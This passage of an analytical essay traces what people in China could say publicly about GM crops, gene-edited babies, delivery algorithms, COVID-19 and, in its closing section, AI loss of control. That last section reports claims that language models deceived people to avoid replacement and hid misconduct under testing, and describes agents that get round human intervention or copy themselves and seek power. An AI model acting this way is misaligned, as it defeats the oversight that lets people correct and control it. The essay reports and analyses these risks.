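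The same regulation gave the authorities more influence over future public outcries. Companies must promote "positive energy" and be able to adjust trending lists by hand to match "mainstream" values. They must also register any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The *Renwu* article had spread through the kind of feeds and trending lists that the rules now cover.

The effect on riders is uncertain. Meituan said in its public filing that it calculated four possible delivery times and displayed the longest. An engineering manager at one of the two platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had been a top priority. But Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling and insecure.

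### Experts, the public and what each could say

On the five limits, the three disputes compare as follows.

| Limit | GM crops, 2014–2017 | Gene-edited babies, after 28 November 2018 | Delivery algorithms, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | Open, and a state magazine set out both sides | Restricted: censors deleted even some explanations of the science | Open, with support from state media |
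| Local blame | Open for illegal planting in the provinces | Open for He Jiankui; restricted for reports on failed ethical review | Open for the platforms |
| Central blame | Cui could accuse the agriculture ministry of secrecy | Censors often deleted criticism of the government or its regulators | A CCTV channel called past oversight lax; no known attacks on the leadership |
| Independent organisers | Cui campaigned for more than three years | WeChat blocked a statement by a scientific society | Police detained Chen |
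| Collective action | No known protests | No known protests | Police detained strike leaders |

Chinese scientists and ethicists published on the gene-edited babies for years, long after public discussion had faded. In early 2023 the University of Kent in Britain held an online meeting about He Jiankui's new plans for a gene therapy, and about 70 of the 110 participants were in China, according to the university's *Looking Back into the Future* (2023). The organisers said they had shown that the plans had little substance.

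Even experts were blocked when they tried to reach a wide audience. WeChat blocked a statement by the Chinese Society for Stem Cell Research condemning the experiment, even though the society was on the government's side. One biologist told Lei that a newspaper had interviewed him about the ethics of gene editing but could not print the interview. The discussions that survived had small audiences or took place in specialist journals and at meetings organised abroad.

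Some leading scientists preferred to keep the public out of expert discussions. The Hong Kong summit might have taken place in Beijing, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences declined to host it because foreign academies insisted on admitting the public and the press. University biologists complained to Lei that a few well-connected scientists controlled expert discussion in China and excluded other researchers as well as the public.

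Joy Zhang, who directs a research centre at the University of Kent, said in Times Higher Education's *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’* (2023) that censorship of the case had prevented a "crucial" discussion of research ethics. Zhang also warned that privately funded researchers could still avoid rules that applied to publicly funded ones. *Caixin* and *Sanlian Life Weekly* had been examining similar weaknesses in oversight when censors began deleting links to their reports.

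In the dispute over GM crops, by contrast, experts mostly supported the technology and the government supported the experts, but a television presenter and his followers kept the argument going for years. The leadership had not yet decided how fast to proceed, so opponents could claim to be urging the caution that Xi had asked for. In the delivery case, experts and the public needed each other. Sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had studied riders for years, but their findings became a national issue only because of a magazine story. Legal and technical advisers then turned the complaint into a rule.

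Public pressure changed the law most readily where the change conflicted little with the leadership's goals. Officials already wanted to restrain the delivery platforms, and a ban on implanting edited embryos did not stop China from developing gene-edited crops. GM food was a harder choice because the leadership wanted the crops. Public pressure led to a long delay, but planting expanded once food security seemed more urgent.

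## COVID-19: the openings of January 2020 and December 2022

China's leaders twice changed, almost overnight, what people could say about COVID-19. On 20 January 2020 they admitted that a new coronavirus was spreading from person to person, and for about two weeks reporters investigated the outbreak in Wuhan with unusual freedom. In December 2022 they abandoned "zero-COVID", the policy of stopping every outbreak with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. People had abused a famous doctor the year before for an opinion that now became the official one, and Weibo began suspending users who attacked medical experts.

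### Warnings and reprimands

On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a test report on a patient with unexplained pneumonia. She circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent a photograph of it to a former classmate, also a doctor. By that night the picture had spread among the city's doctors. One of them, Li Wenliang, an eye specialist at the same hospital, warned colleagues in a WeChat group. The hospital accused Ai of "manufacturing rumours", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020).

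On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had taken action against eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia. Two days later they had Li sign a letter that accused him of "making false comments" and severely disturbing social order. The letter was legally doubtful, because police who penalise someone must issue a formal decision, and the law gives no basis for using a letter of reprimand instead (Library of Congress, 2020).

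On 31 December, the day before the police announcement, the live-streaming app YY added 45 keywords on the outbreak to its list of banned words, according to Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020). Wuhan's health commission issued its first public notice about the pneumonia the same day. The keywords included "Unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "Wuhan seafood market" and the very broad "SARS variation". YY stores the list inside the app and downloads a new version each time the app runs. Citizen Lab researchers had worked out how to decode the list, and had checked it for changes every hour since February 2015.

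This list is complete and dated to the hour, so it is better evidence of timing than most leaked directives. At least one company, YY, was blocking news of the outbreak three weeks before the government admitted that the virus spread between people. The list does not show who told YY to block the news, but Wuhan's health commission had forbidden medical workers to release information the previous day, so official pressure is likely.

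The earliest known propaganda directive on the outbreak dates from 2 January. Another, two days later, banned foreign reports and any link to SARS, according to China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, January 4, 2020* (2020). On 14 January national health officials warned of a major public health event, but only in a closed conference call, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*. Wuhan reported no new cases from 11 to 17 January, while Hubei province's legislature and advisory body were meeting.

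### Two weeks of reporting

On 20 January Xi Jinping issued a public instruction on the outbreak while touring Yunnan province. He required officials to release the latest information promptly, according to CGTN's *Chinese President Xi Jinping orders resolute efforts to curb coronavirus epidemic* (2020). China Daily (2020) reported that the instruction also told them to guide public opinion and uphold social stability. The same day Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist whom many Chinese people trusted for his candour about SARS, confirmed on state television that the virus passed between people.

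A directive issued that day, and again in nearly the same words on 21 January, told editors to report official information promptly and to delete "rumor and false speculation" (China Digital Times' *Minitrue Plus Five* (2025)). If this counts as the first restricting order, it came on the same day as the opening, as it did for "Under the Dome". But the directive did not forbid reporters to investigate, and many did. On 21 January an article accusing officials of concealment spread rapidly online.

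Thirteen commercial outlets sent journalists to Wuhan after 20 January, according to an analysis cited in Sixth Tone's *How COVID-19 Changed the Conversation About Chinese Journalism*. Xiao Hui, an investigative reporter for *Caixin*, arrived two days before the city's lockdown began on 23 January, and her team stayed for more than 70 days (Caixin Global, *Reporters' Notebook*, 2020). The Global Investigative Journalism Network judged that Chinese media produced more high-quality investigations in a few months than in the previous several years. It attributed this partly to a short "window of opportunity" in which the authorities tacitly allowed the reporting while they watched public opinion.

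On 28 January the Supreme People's Court published an article defending the people whom the Wuhan police had accused. According to the article, the "rumour" had been basically true, and people might have put on masks and avoided the market if they had believed it. As Quartz pointed out, the article was neither a ruling nor an official statement, but it came out under the name of the court's official mouthpiece, so editors could cite it. The article did not protect ordinary users. By one count that Citizen Lab quotes, police penalised people in 254 cases of "spreading rumours" between 22 and 28 January.

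### The order to tighten control

On 3 February Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee to strengthen the regulation of online media and to deal with people who used the moment to "spread rumors and cause trouble". In the same speech, which the party journal Qiushi published as *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020), he asked officials to be more transparent and to face existing problems squarely.

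In the speech, Xi also said he had set requirements for controlling the disease at a meeting on 7 January, 13 days before his public instruction. He presumably meant to show that he had acted early, but the date implied that the leadership had known of the outbreak during most of the silence of early January. Until the speech, people could blame that silence on Wuhan and Hubei.

Lower offices acted within days. On 5 February the CAC announced special inspections of Weibo, Tencent and ByteDance and promised to punish accounts that spread fear. That week WeChat closed thousands of accounts. One woman who lost hers asked whether it was because she had written a few sentences about the shortage of masks (WNYC's *Critics Say China Has Suppressed And Censored Information In Coronavirus Outbreak*). A directive of 6 February, published by China Digital Times, forbade websites to use material from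 independent accounts, or expert opinions and research that the authorities had not approved.

Going by these dates, the leadership ordered tighter control 14 days after the opening began, and an order excluded independent sources after 17 days. Both intervals are much shorter than the two months of relative freedom during SARS. The magazines were still publishing criticism in February, however. On 10 February the state-owned *China Newsweek* reported that leaders had missed a critical chance to contain the virus, and later that month *Caijing* published an interview with a health expert who said that local hospitals and health officials had lied about how the virus spread.

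### The death of Li Wenliang

Li caught the virus after returning to work. From his hospital bed, he told *Caixin* that "a healthy society should have more than one voice". He died on the night of 6 February, aged 33, but the hospital did not record his death until early on the 7th, after reportedly still trying for hours to revive him.

Two directives on his death have leaked, both dated 6 February. One banned the media from reporting it. The other allowed reports from approved sources but banned pop-up alerts, comment and special pages, and ordered websites to withdraw the topic gradually from their lists of popular searches. The second closely fits what Roberts calls friction, because it was meant to make the news fade without an obvious ban. It failed that night because the order leaked onto Weibo and made people angrier. According to Freedom House, a hashtag demanding freedom of speech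 had more than two million views in five hours before censors removed it.

In internal documents obtained by ProPublica and the *New York Times*, officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) called Li Wenliang's death an "unprecedented challenge" and warned of a "butterfly effect". They had to let people grieve, but the day after Li died they listed a video of his mother crying as an example of material that stirred up public opinion. Local offices were to look out for pictures of candles or people in masks, and for plain black images. Paid commenters were to join the discussion without revealing who they were, and to avoid "crude patriotism and sarcastic praise".

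*Public Sentiment on Chinese Social Media during the Emergence of COVID-19* (Lu, Pan and Xu, 2021), the largest quantitative study of these weeks, analysed 4.3 million Weibo posts from December 2019 to February 2020 to measure whom people blamed. Research assistants labelled about 10,500 posts by hand, and Lu, Pan and Xu trained a language model on them to find criticism and support in the rest. About 6.4% of posts on the epidemic criticised someone and 8.1% praised someone. The most common target of criticism was the Chinese public, for going out without masks or eating wild animals. Local governments came second, with 25% of critical posts, and the central government received 6%.

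Li's death changed this. The researchers read 200 critical posts from 23 January, the day of the Wuhan lockdown, and 200 from 7 February. The share that criticised the central government rose from 3% to 11%. These are small numbers, about six posts against 22, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The central government's share of the praise fell from 22% to 9%. In many of the later posts, people objected to censorship itself and blamed it for letting the virus spread.

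The posts were collected in April 2020, after censors had deleted some, so criticism of the central government may have risen more than the study shows. But a second collection of a million posts, copied before most deletions, had similar overall proportions of criticism and praise. People did express anger at the government, but such posts were never close to a majority.

### What WeChat blocked

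WeChat keeps its banned words on its own servers, so outsiders cannot download the list as they could YY's, but Citizen Lab found some of the words by experiment. From 1 January to 15 February 2020, its researchers collected news articles from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan and sent each article's text through a group chat between three test accounts, one registered to a Chinese phone number. If the Chinese account did not receive a message, they shortened the text until they had the fewest characters that still triggered the block. Most blocks required several words together, such as "Xi Jinping" and "epidemic spread".

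The researchers found 516 blocked keyword combinations about the epidemic, 132 in January and 384 in the first half of February. The increase is consistent with the orders of early February. But it is weaker evidence of timing than YY's list, because the researchers could detect a block only when an article contained a blocked combination, and by February there were many more articles about the virus.

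The combinations fell into seven groups:

| Subject | Blocked combinations |
|---|---|
| Central leaders, mostly Xi | 192 |
| Government bodies and policies | 138 |
| Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan | 99 |
| Speculation, such as "Wuhan pneumonia epidemic out of control" | 38 |
| Factual information about the disease | 23 |
| Li Wenliang | 19 |
| Petitions and other collective action | 7 |

Many of the blocked phrases were neutral. WeChat stopped messages that said Xi had gone to Wuhan, and others that repeated facts from articles people in China could read elsewhere. One blocked combination came from a Foreign Ministry briefing of 3 February, in which the spokesperson said China had told the United States about the epidemic 30 times since 3 January. Chinese readers could infer that their government had begun informing Washington more than two weeks before it informed them. The company probably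 blocked some neutral phrases out of excessive caution, but the concentration on Xi is too great to be an accident.

The test shows that WeChat blocked mentions of central leaders on a large scale when no protest was in prospect. The counts of 192 and seven do not show that WeChat gave leaders 27 times the priority it gave protests. The researchers tested more articles from state media than from any other source, and state media seldom print calls to petition the government. A count of combinations also does not measure how many messages each one stopped.

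The blocking continued after the epidemic in China had subsided. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) collected 2,174 blocked keyword combinations between 18 January and 14 May. From March, many were about foreign criticism of China and its dispute with the United States over the virus's origin. Others were still about Li, including a proposal in the US Senate to name the street outside the Chinese embassy after him.

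### Ai Fen's interview and the disappearing reports

By late February censors were removing accounts of how the epidemic began. *Caixin* reported that the authorities had withheld a genome test result for 14 days, and the article disappeared (Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020)). A directive of 21 February, which China Digital Times published, discouraged retrospectives on the first month of the lockdown.

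*Renwu*, the magazine that would expose the delivery platforms six months later, published an interview with Ai Fen on 10 March, the day Xi first visited Wuhan during the epidemic. Ai described her reprimand and said she regretted keeping quiet afterwards, because several colleagues had since died. She rejected the title of whistleblower and called herself the one who had handed out the whistles. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Evade Social Media Censors to Repost Doctor's Banned Virus Essay* reports that the article soon disappeared from the magazine's website and the printed copies from shops.

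Readers kept the article circulating by reposting it in forms the filters did not yet recognise. They posted it backwards, in Korean, in Morse code, in emojis, in the four-digit codes once used for Chinese telegrams, and in an Elvish script from *The Lord of the Rings*. The Taipei Times (2020) counted at least five languages and 22 formats. Some copies stayed up for minutes and others for hours. Zhan Jiang, the journalism professor who had commented on the smog film, said that the system of deletion had "collapsed temporarily" but would recover. Most of these versions were hard to read, so they did more to show defiance than to inform anyone who had missed the original.

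On 23 March, journalism students and teachers at Nanjing Normal University published a list of at least 41 news reports about the epidemic that had been deleted since 23 January, most of them about official failures or conditions in Hubei. Their own report was deleted within 24 hours, according to CPJ's *China’s COVID-19 countermeasures include restricting press freedom* (2020). One of the deleted articles, in the normally loyal *Global Times*, said that Wuhan's disease control centre had rejected early alerts from hospitals. Blaming local officials had been acceptable in January, but by March such criticism had been deleted even when a party newspaper published it.

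### Zhang Zhan and the citizen journalists

Censors removed articles by professional reporters, but some people who reported without an employer were detained. Chen Qiushi, a lawyer who posted videos from Wuhan's hospitals, disappeared on 6 February 2020. Li Zehua, who had also gone to the city to film, disappeared on 26 February and returned two months later, saying that he had been in "supervised quarantine". In April police arrested volunteers from Terminus 2049, a project that saved censored articles. Two of them, Cai Wei and Chen Mei, were later sentenced to 15 months in prison.

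Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer from Shanghai, had also travelled to Wuhan and posted videos of the hospitals and streets. Police arrested her in mid-May. Less than a month earlier, the CAC had published an article praising Wuhan's video bloggers for documenting life under quarantine. In December 2020 a Shanghai court sentenced Zhang to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", the charge Zhao Lianhai had faced. She had not organised a protest, and she differed from the bloggers the CAC had praised mainly in criticising the authorities, and perhaps in publishing on foreign platforms.

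In March 2020 a central investigation found that Wuhan police had improperly reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. In April the government named him a martyr. Yet Citizen Lab found that in the same month WeChat blocked a message that combined his name with "Xinhua News Agency", "martyrs" and "CCP". The leadership presented Li as a loyal doctor whom local police had wronged, and it wanted people to tell only that version of his story.

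### Zhang Wenhong and coexistence

By the summer of 2021 the country had kept the virus out for most of a year, and state media treated zero-COVID as proof that China's political system was better than the West's. On 29 July, during an outbreak in Nanjing, Zhang Wenhong wrote on Weibo that the world would have to learn to coexist with the virus. Zhang headed the infectious disease department at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and was one of China's most popular doctors. He said that China would need the wisdom to reopen to the world while protecting its people, but he did not propose dropping the controls.

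A week later Gao Qiang, the official who had announced Beijing's true SARS figures in 2003, published an article attacking the idea of coexisting with the virus on a health platform run by the *People's Daily*. The article did not name Zhang, but readers knew he was the target. Nationalist users accused Zhang of serving foreign interests and of plagiarising his doctoral thesis. Fudan University investigated the thesis and cleared him. By then Zhang had written that China's existing strategy was the right one for the time being. A teacher in Jiangxi province who suggested online that one city should try living with the virus was detained for 15 days.

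Zhang had presented his view as expert advice, which Repnikova describes as the safest form of criticism. This protected Zhang, who kept his post, but it did not protect his proposal. On 5 May 2022, with Shanghai under lockdown, the Politburo Standing Committee made it explicit that the debate was closed, calling for a struggle against all words and acts that "distort, doubt or deny" the policy.

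In Shanghai, people were short of food and could see for themselves that the policy was failing. *How People Perceive The Dynamic Zero-COVID Policy* (2023), a small linguistic study of posts about the policy, found anger within the city and support for the government outside it. State accounts posted about soldiers and nurses who had come to help. When a user complained about conditions in the Shanghai town of Qingcun, the town reported the user to the police for "deliberately distorting facts", according to an example in *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025). In April, censors kept removing copies of "Voices of April", a video of residents' recorded pleas, from WeChat, much as they had done with Ai's interview.

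### The protests and the reversal

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines, though officials denied this. Crowds gathered in Urumqi the next night, and protests spread over the weekend to Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and dozens of campuses. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to stand for what they could not say. In Shanghai some shouted for Xi to step down.

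The authorities suppressed the protests but conceded much of what the protesters wanted. Police filled the streets, checked phones for foreign apps and detained people for weeks or months afterwards, and censors removed videos of the crowds. Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier in charge of the epidemic response, said on 30 November that the virus was causing less severe illness and that the country faced a "new situation". On 7 December the government ended most mass testing and let people with mild infections stay at home.

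The protests' influence on the decision is uncertain, but they are more likely to have brought it forward than to have caused it. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, two weeks before the fire. Omicron was spreading too fast for testing and quarantine to stop it, and a senior World Health Organization official said that infections had surged before the rules changed. Local governments were also running out of money for testing. But the government ended three years of gradual adjustment within ten days of the largest protests in decades, in winter and with many old people unvaccinated. If it had been acting only on medical advice, it would probably have prepared longer.

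The leadership never presented the change as a response to public argument. Two days after the announcement, Xinhua published *Xi Focus*, a timeline of Xi's handling of the epidemic that it said would reveal "what was done right". The timeline starts on 20 January 2020 and omits the 7 January meeting, which Xi had cited in his own defence.

### Which opinion was allowed

State media now said that omicron was mild and that each person was "first responsible" for their own health. The view Zhang Wenhong had expressed in 2021 had become policy, and people could discuss infections, medicine shortages and how to treat a fever. They could also complain that local officials had enforced the old rules too harshly, because the health authorities had themselves blamed local officials for going too far. In his New Year address, Xi said it was natural for people in a large country to hold different views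 on the same issue.

Weibo permitted a narrower range of opinion. On 5 January 2023, 29 days after the reversal, the company announced that it had dealt with 12,854 violations, including attacks on experts, scholars and medical workers, and had suspended or banned 1,120 accounts. Supporters of zero-COVID had accused some experts of surrendering to the virus, while other users had mocked those who defended lockdowns in November and dismissed the danger in December. The totals do not show how many users from each group Weibo punished. It was risky to ask why the experts had changed their minds, because the answer involved the people who had decided on the reversal.

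In August 2021 a user could attack Zhang for favouring coexistence and face no known penalty, while police detained a teacher who agreed with him. By January 2023 a user who attacked a doctor risked a penalty. The leadership had changed which opinion it protected, but it had never protected debate between the two. A leader's endorsement is therefore less valuable to independent speakers than it looks, because people who repeat an approved warning are safe only while it remains approved.

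The death toll was the most sensitive information about the hazard itself. Officials at first counted only patients who died of respiratory failure, and on some days they reported no deaths while crematoria were visibly overwhelmed. On 14 January 2023 they disclosed nearly 60,000 hospital deaths since 8 December. The CAC then began a Lunar New Year campaign against epidemic rumours and gloomy content, and on 16 February the leadership declared a "decisive victory".

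| Limit | 20 January to March 2020 | December 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | Open, mainly with official figures; filters blocked speculation about the real toll | Open for infections and treatment; restricted for deaths |
| Local blame | Open for Wuhan and Hubei at first; many reports gone by late March | Open for excessive enforcement of the old rules |
| Central blame | Blocked on WeChat; some criticism on Weibo after Li's death | Closed, including the question of who had delayed the change |
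| Independent organisers | Citizen journalists and archivists disappeared or went to prison | Police detained people who had taken part in the protests |
| Collective action | Filters blocked petitions | Police broke up the November protests and prevented new ones |

### Threats to leaders and threats of crowds

King and colleagues' theory predicts that censors act only when a crowd might gather. In early 2020 crowds could not gather in Wuhan, where people could not leave their homes, and were unlikely to elsewhere. Xi still ordered tighter control on 3 February, when WeChat was blocking even neutral references to him.

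That order did not follow a clear attack on the leadership either. Li was still alive three days later, and the criticism that peaked around 31 January concerned medical supplies in Hubei and blamed local officials. Bad news was accumulating, with 13 outlets in Wuhan and new cases rising daily, which is closer to Lorentzen's cap. In his speech, Xi gave anxiety and fear as the reason for guiding opinion. The threat to central leaders became visible on 7 February and can explain why the controls stayed and grew stricter. It also explains what happened to Ai's interview, which criticised only hospital managers and local officials but appeared on the day of Xi's visit.

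After Li's death, officials did worry about people acting together. They searched for candles and black squares, and police detained people who had formed groups to save deleted posts. None of this was a street protest, and the earlier experiments had found no clear increase in censorship for a campaign that stayed online. By 2020 the authorities evidently treated more kinds of activity as collective action than the researchers had observed in 2013.

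In November 2022 crowds called for Xi to go, combining protest with criticism of the leadership, so that week's deletions don't show which of the two explanations is right. The suspensions of January 2023 fit neither explanation well, because nobody was gathering to protest against epidemiologists and most of the people attacked were doctors and professors. But these experts were now defending a decision that the leadership had made in a hurry, so attacking them was an indirect way of attacking that decision. Across the whole pandemic, what censors removed depended more on how closely a post touched the central leadership than on whether it might draw a crowd, although crowds drew the harshest police response.

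### What people in China can say about the pandemic now

The government set out its current position in a white paper on 28 April 2025, ten days after the White House put up a web page blaming a laboratory in Wuhan. The paper says China shared information promptly, calls a laboratory leak extremely unlikely and suggests that the virus may have appeared in the United States earlier than Americans admit. Chinese media can repeat these claims, and Chinese scientists can publish technical work on samples from the Wuhan market. But a World Health Organization advisory group said in June 2025 that China had still not handed over genetic sequences from early patients or information about safety at the city's laboratories.

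Debate about the handling of the epidemic is more restricted than debate about its origin, since the official account of the handling leaves little to argue about. China held no official commemoration of the fifth anniversary of the Wuhan lockdown in January 2025. That month a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin to three and a half years in prison for a documentary about the 2022 protests. Zhang Zhan left prison in May 2024, and police detained her again three months later after she wrote about other activists. In September 2025 she received a second four-year sentence, on the same charge as the first, according to Reporters Without Borders.

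Li Wenliang's last Weibo post is still online and serves as a small unofficial memorial. For years people have used the comments to tell him about their exams, their illnesses and the weather, and few of the messages mention the government.

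## AI loss of control, 2025 to December 2026: what has opened and what has not

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控) of AI. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that systems act beyond human direction or correction. Over the next few months party publications, engineers and news sites discussed the danger openly, and in November the party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. But Xi's speech did not lift any known ban on discussing it. The *People's Daily* had printed an interview about the danger in January, and Chinese diplomats had raised it in 2023.

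### The official statements

| Date | Speaker or publication | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; AI must be controllable (可控) |
| 9 January 2026 | Zeng Yi, in the *People's Daily* | "Alignment failure and loss of control" (对齐失败和失控) |
| Late January 2026 | Xi, to party officials | New technology must not "spiral out of control" |
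| 17 July 2026 | Xi, at the World AI Conference | Loss of control (失控); "inherent and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险) |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Threats to social stability and from cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | A "self-accelerating trend" in AI |
| Mid-November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal | "Intelligence explosion" or "burst" (智能爆发) |

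The Politburo's 2025 study session was its first on AI since 2018. In the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi talks mainly about chips, software, talent and industry. In one paragraph on risk, he asks for new laws, early warnings and emergency plans.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, gave the first prominent warning of 2026. On 9 January a commentator from the *People's Daily* asked him why the world was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. In the Chinese text, Zeng said that the central risks were loss of control and a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human values. He said that existing language models had deceived people to avoid being replaced and hidden misconduct when they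 noticed they were being tested. He argued that it was better to slow down slightly than to lead humanity into an irreversible disaster.

China Daily followed with English excerpts on 12 February in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a notice that the views were not necessarily the paper's own. The excerpts keep the advice to slow down but omit the examples of deception and the sentence about loss of control. The editors may have cut these only for length.

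Sources disagree about whether Xi's warning of late January was specifically about AI. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a reprinted *New York Times* report, says it was. But Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that Xi was discussing future technologies in general. Arcesati considers the July speech his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, points out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, if they mentioned it at all.

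Xinhua's commentary on the July speech repeated Xi's demand that AI remain "safe and controllable" but did not use the phrase "loss of control". The phrase appeared in a headline on the *Qiushi* website a week later, after an accident in the United States gave editors a story in which to use it.

Chen's September essay was about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which he thought could endanger China's critical information systems. The governance framework, which China released the same month in Chinese and English, is more relevant to loss of control in the researchers' sense. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the framework calls for vigilance about whether AI's accelerating progress could exceed human control.

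The framework had two earlier versions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea to the first, issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, the CAC added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

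### The *Qiushi* article

*Qiushi* published its article on 16 November, three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) summarises the article as warning that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with human expectations, and that humanity might not survive the result. Matt Sheehan, who studied China's algorithm rules, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

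Some Chinese readers dispute the translation. *Qiushi* wrote 智能爆发, which can mean a "burst" of intelligence and could just mean that AI is advancing quickly. The usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. The columnist Yu Huashen had used that term in August on the popular business site Sina Finance to explain how AI that improves its own algorithms might compress ten years of progress into one. The warning about human survival is equally serious under either translation, though the choice affects how sudden the danger sounds.

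The CAC's website had already carried a similar warning about survival, so the idea was not new to officials. The *Qiushi* article carried more weight because the journal publishes Xi's own speeches, and an editor who wants to run a story about human extinction can now cite it. But *Qiushi* also publishes articles that do not commit the leadership to anything, and some readers took this one as the journal's own view. The journal did not call for AI development to slow down.

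Five months earlier, in June, its sister magazine, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, had printed almost the opposite opinion. Yang Jianlei wrote there that AI was a tool of production and not a form of digital life. Yang argued that panic about machines replacing people came from ignorance of the technology and could lead China into strategic mistakes. Party theorists were evidently free to disagree about the nature of AI, at least in 2026.

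### What officials may mean by control

"Loss of control" can describe several problems, and only some of them involve an AI pursuing its own aims.

The April 2025 summary uses "controllable" in two ways. Xi wanted AI itself to be controllable, and he wanted chips and software to be "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), so that foreign governments could not cut off China's supply. Securing that supply would not ensure that people could stop an AI system.

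Regulators also use "loss of control" to describe ordinary software failures. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" alongside tampered data and security holes, and told developers to make sure they could detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. A delivery company would have this problem if its purchasing agent ordered a thousand unwanted batteries.

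Xi's phrase "inherent and derivative risks" is equally open to interpretation. Arcesati thinks it might show concern about flaws in how models are designed. In November, Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, explained "derivative risks" more precisely. According to Guangming Online, he said these risks arise when an agent has no technical fault but does things that people neither wanted nor authorised. An agent doesn't need to be conscious to do this. If it gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it.

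Fang blamed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, with less regard for how it gets them. He proposed four limits. An AI may make plans, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goal, approve its own upgrades, keep expanding its resources or give itself wider permissions. Nobody has shown that Xi meant "derivative" in Fang's sense, but if he did, his speech referred to the same danger that worries many Western researchers.

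Control can also have a broader meaning, which includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. Arcesati describes one essay as leaning towards this meaning. It is probably "Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool", a commentary published under the *Qiushi* pen name Wen Ping two days before Xi's speech.

Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control over society. Chen's essay fits this reading. It does not mention human extinction, and Chen's first worry is that fake videos, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Existing Chinese law has similar priorities. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the *New York Times* that California requires AI companies to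 plan for systems that exceed human control, while China's rules concentrate on information and data.

The CAC's frameworks are the best evidence that some officials mean exactly what AI researchers mean by "loss of control", because they describe in detail AI systems that copy themselves and seek power. The evidence about Xi is weaker. He used the phrase in a public speech but did not explain it, so many different people can cite him, but officials can also decide later that a frightening video about AI is itself a loss of control.

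### Was the subject ever forbidden?

There is good evidence that the leadership encouraged discussion of AI loss of control in 2026, but little evidence that anyone had restricted it before.

Chinese officials were discussing the danger three years before Xi's speech. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and that people needed to be able to press a stop button. Zeng Yi told the same meeting that AI might replace humanity and cause its extinction, and the *Global Times* published his remarks. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. MIRI chose statements that suggest China would cooperate, but both of these were public.

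Zeng said this again in Beijing on 4 July 2026, 13 days before Xi spoke. The nationalist news site Guancha took its headline from him, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed", 2026), and Sina, one of China's largest portals, reposted the article. Earlier that summer, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai prepared a report on superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang and colleagues, 2026), for a forum at the conference where Xi was to speak.

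No order against discussing AI loss of control is known from before 2026, but this is weak evidence that the topic was open, because few directives have leaked in the past decade. Chinese officials and experts also addressed many of their early warnings to foreigners, at the United Nations or in English-language newspapers, where they can often speak more freely. But the CAC, China's internet regulator, wrote its 2024 framework for Chinese companies, and a censor would have had trouble banning discussion of a scenario that the CAC had just published.

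"Promoted" describes what happened in 2026 more accurately than "permitted", which could imply that the subject was previously banned. In his speech, Xi told officials that the subject mattered and gave editors a quotation that would protect them. Newspapers may also have published more about it as a result, but nobody has published a count of articles before and after July.

### Experts, companies and borrowed warnings

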